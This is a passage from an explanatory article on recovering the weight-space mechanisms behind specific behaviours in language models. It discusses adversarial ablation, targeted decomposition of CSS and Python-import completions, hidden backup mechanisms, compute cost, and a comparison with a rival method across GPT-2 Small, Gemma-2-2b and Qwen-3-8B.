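| Off | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Random or adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The six-piece circuit contains almost none of the pieces that suppress other predictions, though it otherwise looks convincing. Some of its pieces carry the information that a princess is female, and others recognise the verb and favour a pronoun. It even works on "The lady lost", which wasn't used to find it. Using only random ablation gave a 14-piece circuit that failed the adversarial test as badly as the six-piece one.

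Bushnaq and colleagues believe that this problem affects much of the earlier work on circuits. That is plausible, but failing an adversarial test doesn't prove that all 144 additional pieces help produce "her". Every piece is on in normal use, and the effects of some may cancel out until an adversary removes half of them. The 150-piece circuit is also incomplete, because an adversary can still lower its probability of "her" to 0.443.

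### Recovering only the weights behind one behaviour

Someone studying a detector doesn't need to decompose everything the model can do. Running the method only on the relevant inputs, as Christensen and Smith did, is cheaper but leaves the pieces partly arbitrary. Suppose we decompose the identity matrix using only the input (1, 0). The following split would look perfect:

[1 0 / 0 1] = [1 5 / 0 0] + [0 −5 / 0 1]

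The first piece alone gives the right output for (1, 0). But if we delete it to remove that ability, the remaining matrix turns (0, 1) into (−5, 1). The 5 is arbitrary, because nothing in the data depends on it.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, prevent this by training on ordinary text as well. Their method, published in July 2026, writes each matrix as

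W′ = Σ m u vᵀ + m_Δ · Δ, where Δ = W − Σ u vᵀ

Δ holds everything that the pieces don't. On the target inputs, an adversary can ablate Δ, so the pieces have to suffice without it. On other text, Δ stays fully on. The importance penalty applies to pieces on both kinds of text but never to Δ, so mechanisms that aren't needed on the target inputs end up in Δ. In the example, the piece containing the 5 would also be important on (0, 1), and training could avoid that penalty by changing the 5 to 0.

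They used the method to find the weights behind CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. It took about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and returned 1,638 pieces. With only those pieces switched on, the model's KL divergence from the original was about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language tested. On English text, the model mostly predicted "the". Many of the pieces were also active on text other than CSS, but ablating some of the more CSS-specific ones made CSS predictions worse and left predictions for other languages unchanged.

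In a twelve-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They erased either completion with almost no effect on other text. They also swapped the output directions of pieces belonging to the two lines, and the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd". Training had not optimised the pieces for such swaps, so the result is good evidence that the model stores these associations in those pieces.

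The number of pieces depends heavily on the target data. For these two prompts, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, while the full decomposition of the same model uses 1,708 for them. One reason is that pieces that always act together on the target inputs can merge into one. The earlier figure of 2.1% is per token, and longer inputs can use a larger share. These two prompts, with three tokens each, already use about 17% of the model's 9,972 pieces, so a C function with hundreds of tokens could use far more.

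### Backups end up in the unused part

Adversarial ablation doesn't solve the problem of redundancy. In the earlier example of a detector with two alarms, A and B, either alarm is enough to trigger a warning. If A has an importance of 1, the adversary can't change it, and the warning appears whatever happens to B. Training can then set B's importance to 0 without any loss.

Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this with a toy model that learned to copy a number in two attention layers. They randomly disabled the layers during training so that either one could copy the number alone. Their method missed many of the pieces involved.

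They then looked for hidden backups in the language models by ablating each piece twice, once in the full model and once with only the recovered pieces on. If removing a piece seems harmless in the full model but not in the recovered circuit, Δ probably contains a backup for it. They found preliminary signs of this for CSS but not for the two lines of Python. The test works for only a small fraction of pieces, so it can't show how common the problem is. Earlier decomposition methods have the same weakness. Someone who removes all the recovered pieces to delete an ability could therefore leave a working backup behind.

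### Cost and scale

The full decomposition took a lot of compute for such a small model. The network that predicts importance values takes in activations from all 24 matrices, and its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model itself. Training ran for 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens in total, and each step required extra passes through the model for the adversary.

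VPD may also work less well on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix from each of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2b and Qwen-3-8B, which has eight billion parameters. To measure how interpretable the pieces were, they gave a language model five texts, four on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

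| Model | VPD: odd one out found | Rival method: odd one out found | VPD: precision of edits | Rival method: precision of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

The last two columns show how precisely the removal of selected pieces changed one chosen feature, relative to the removal of random pieces. A value of 1 means the selected pieces did no better than random ones.

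The rival method, which they developed themselves, ties each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They also used it on all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 Small and found pieces matching several known steps of the name circuit. Unlike VPD, it doesn't require the pieces to add up to the original weights or withstand adversarial ablation. Its pieces may be easier to interpret and edit, but an inactive one can't be assumed to be unused. The comparison also covers only single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD to decompose a whole model at once.

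None of these studies decomposed a detector. Bushnaq and colleagues list vision models as future work, and the decomposition of the matrix from Gemma-2-2b used general text and did not involve asking the model to label code. The targeted method would be the natural choice for the code detector, with C functions as the target inputs and ordinary text as the rest. However, Gemma-2-2b has more than 20 times as many weights as the largest models that researchers have decomposed in this way. The choice of functions would also be critical. If they left out a type of flaw, the method would put any mechanism for detecting it into Δ, along with unrelated mechanisms such as those for French verbs.
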